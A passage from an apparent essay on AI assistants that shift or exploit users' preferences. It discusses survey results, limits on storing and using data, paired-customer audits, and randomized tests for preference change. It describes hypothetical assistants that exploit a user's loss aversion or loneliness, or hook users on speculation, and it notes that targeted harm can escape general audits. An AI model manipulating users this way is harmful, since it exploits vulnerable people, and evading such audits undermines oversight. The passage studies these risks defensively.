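Some users object to influence that falls well short of the legal threshold. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave, taken from the PRISM dataset. They classed 265 people (18 per cent) as opposed to AI that tries to influence its users, and only 12 as in favour. Many of the opponents wanted to make their own decisions. Others objected to political or commercial bias, which the researchers counted in the same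 category, so fewer than 18 per cent may have objected to influence itself.

The figure could also greatly understate the opposition. These people weren't asked whether they minded being influenced. They wrote a few sentences about whatever came to mind, so those who didn't mention influence may still dislike it. In the same answers, 12 per cent asked for an AI that adapts to the situation or to the user, and only 1 per cent rejected personalisation, far fewer than objected to being influenced.

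### Limits on storage and use

Companies could reduce the danger by keeping less information. If Maya's assistant deleted its estimate of her loss aversion, nobody could sell the estimate or use it to set her premium. But deletion would do little to stop a system that can work out the estimate again. Williams and colleagues' model recognised vulnerable users from the current conversation, and Ellis and Huang's agents needed only a person's past choices, with no stored measure of risk attitude. Deleting the estimate may also lead the assistant to misread Maya's next choice.

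Limits on use target the problem more directly. A rule could let the assistant consult Maya's loss aversion when it decides which policies might suit her, but not when it decides how to describe them or what to charge. Auditors could test this by sending the same request from two invented customers who differ only in loss aversion. The assistant might reasonably show them different policies, but if it showed both the same policy, it should give them the same price and odds. It could still explain the odds more simply to a customer who struggles with numbers.

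Such tests find only the differences that auditors think to look for. An auditor who varies loss aversion might miss a system that responds to loneliness. Williams and colleagues also found that general tests can miss harm aimed at a small group, and they recommend inspecting suspicious answers in conversations like those used in training. Outside auditors would need the developer's cooperation to do this.

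### Testing whether preferences have shifted

Developers could also measure whether a system changes its users. Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing. To test for this, developers could give an assistant to a random half of a group of volunteers and measure everyone's risk attitude at the start and again after six months.

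This test would detect a general shift more easily than a targeted one. With 1,000 people in each half, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of one-eighth of a standard deviation. If the assistant instead made 2 per cent of its users bolder by one standard deviation and left the others alone, the average would move by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and the test would need about 39,000 people in each half to have the same chance of detecting it. Developers should therefore also look for unusually large changes in individuals, and check separately on users they have reason to think vulnerable.

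A shift in preferences is not necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict rule under which a system may influence someone only if she would prefer the result to having no system at all, under every set of preferences she might come to have. The rule would prevent much manipulation, but it could also forbid nearly everything else. In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

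A less strict approach is to treat a shift as a reason to investigate. Paul might become bolder because the app taught him that someone decades from retirement can wait for share prices to recover, or because it got him hooked on speculation. His scores could be the same either way. To tell the difference, someone would have to read what the app had sent him and ask whether he would have accepted the change if he had known how it would come about.
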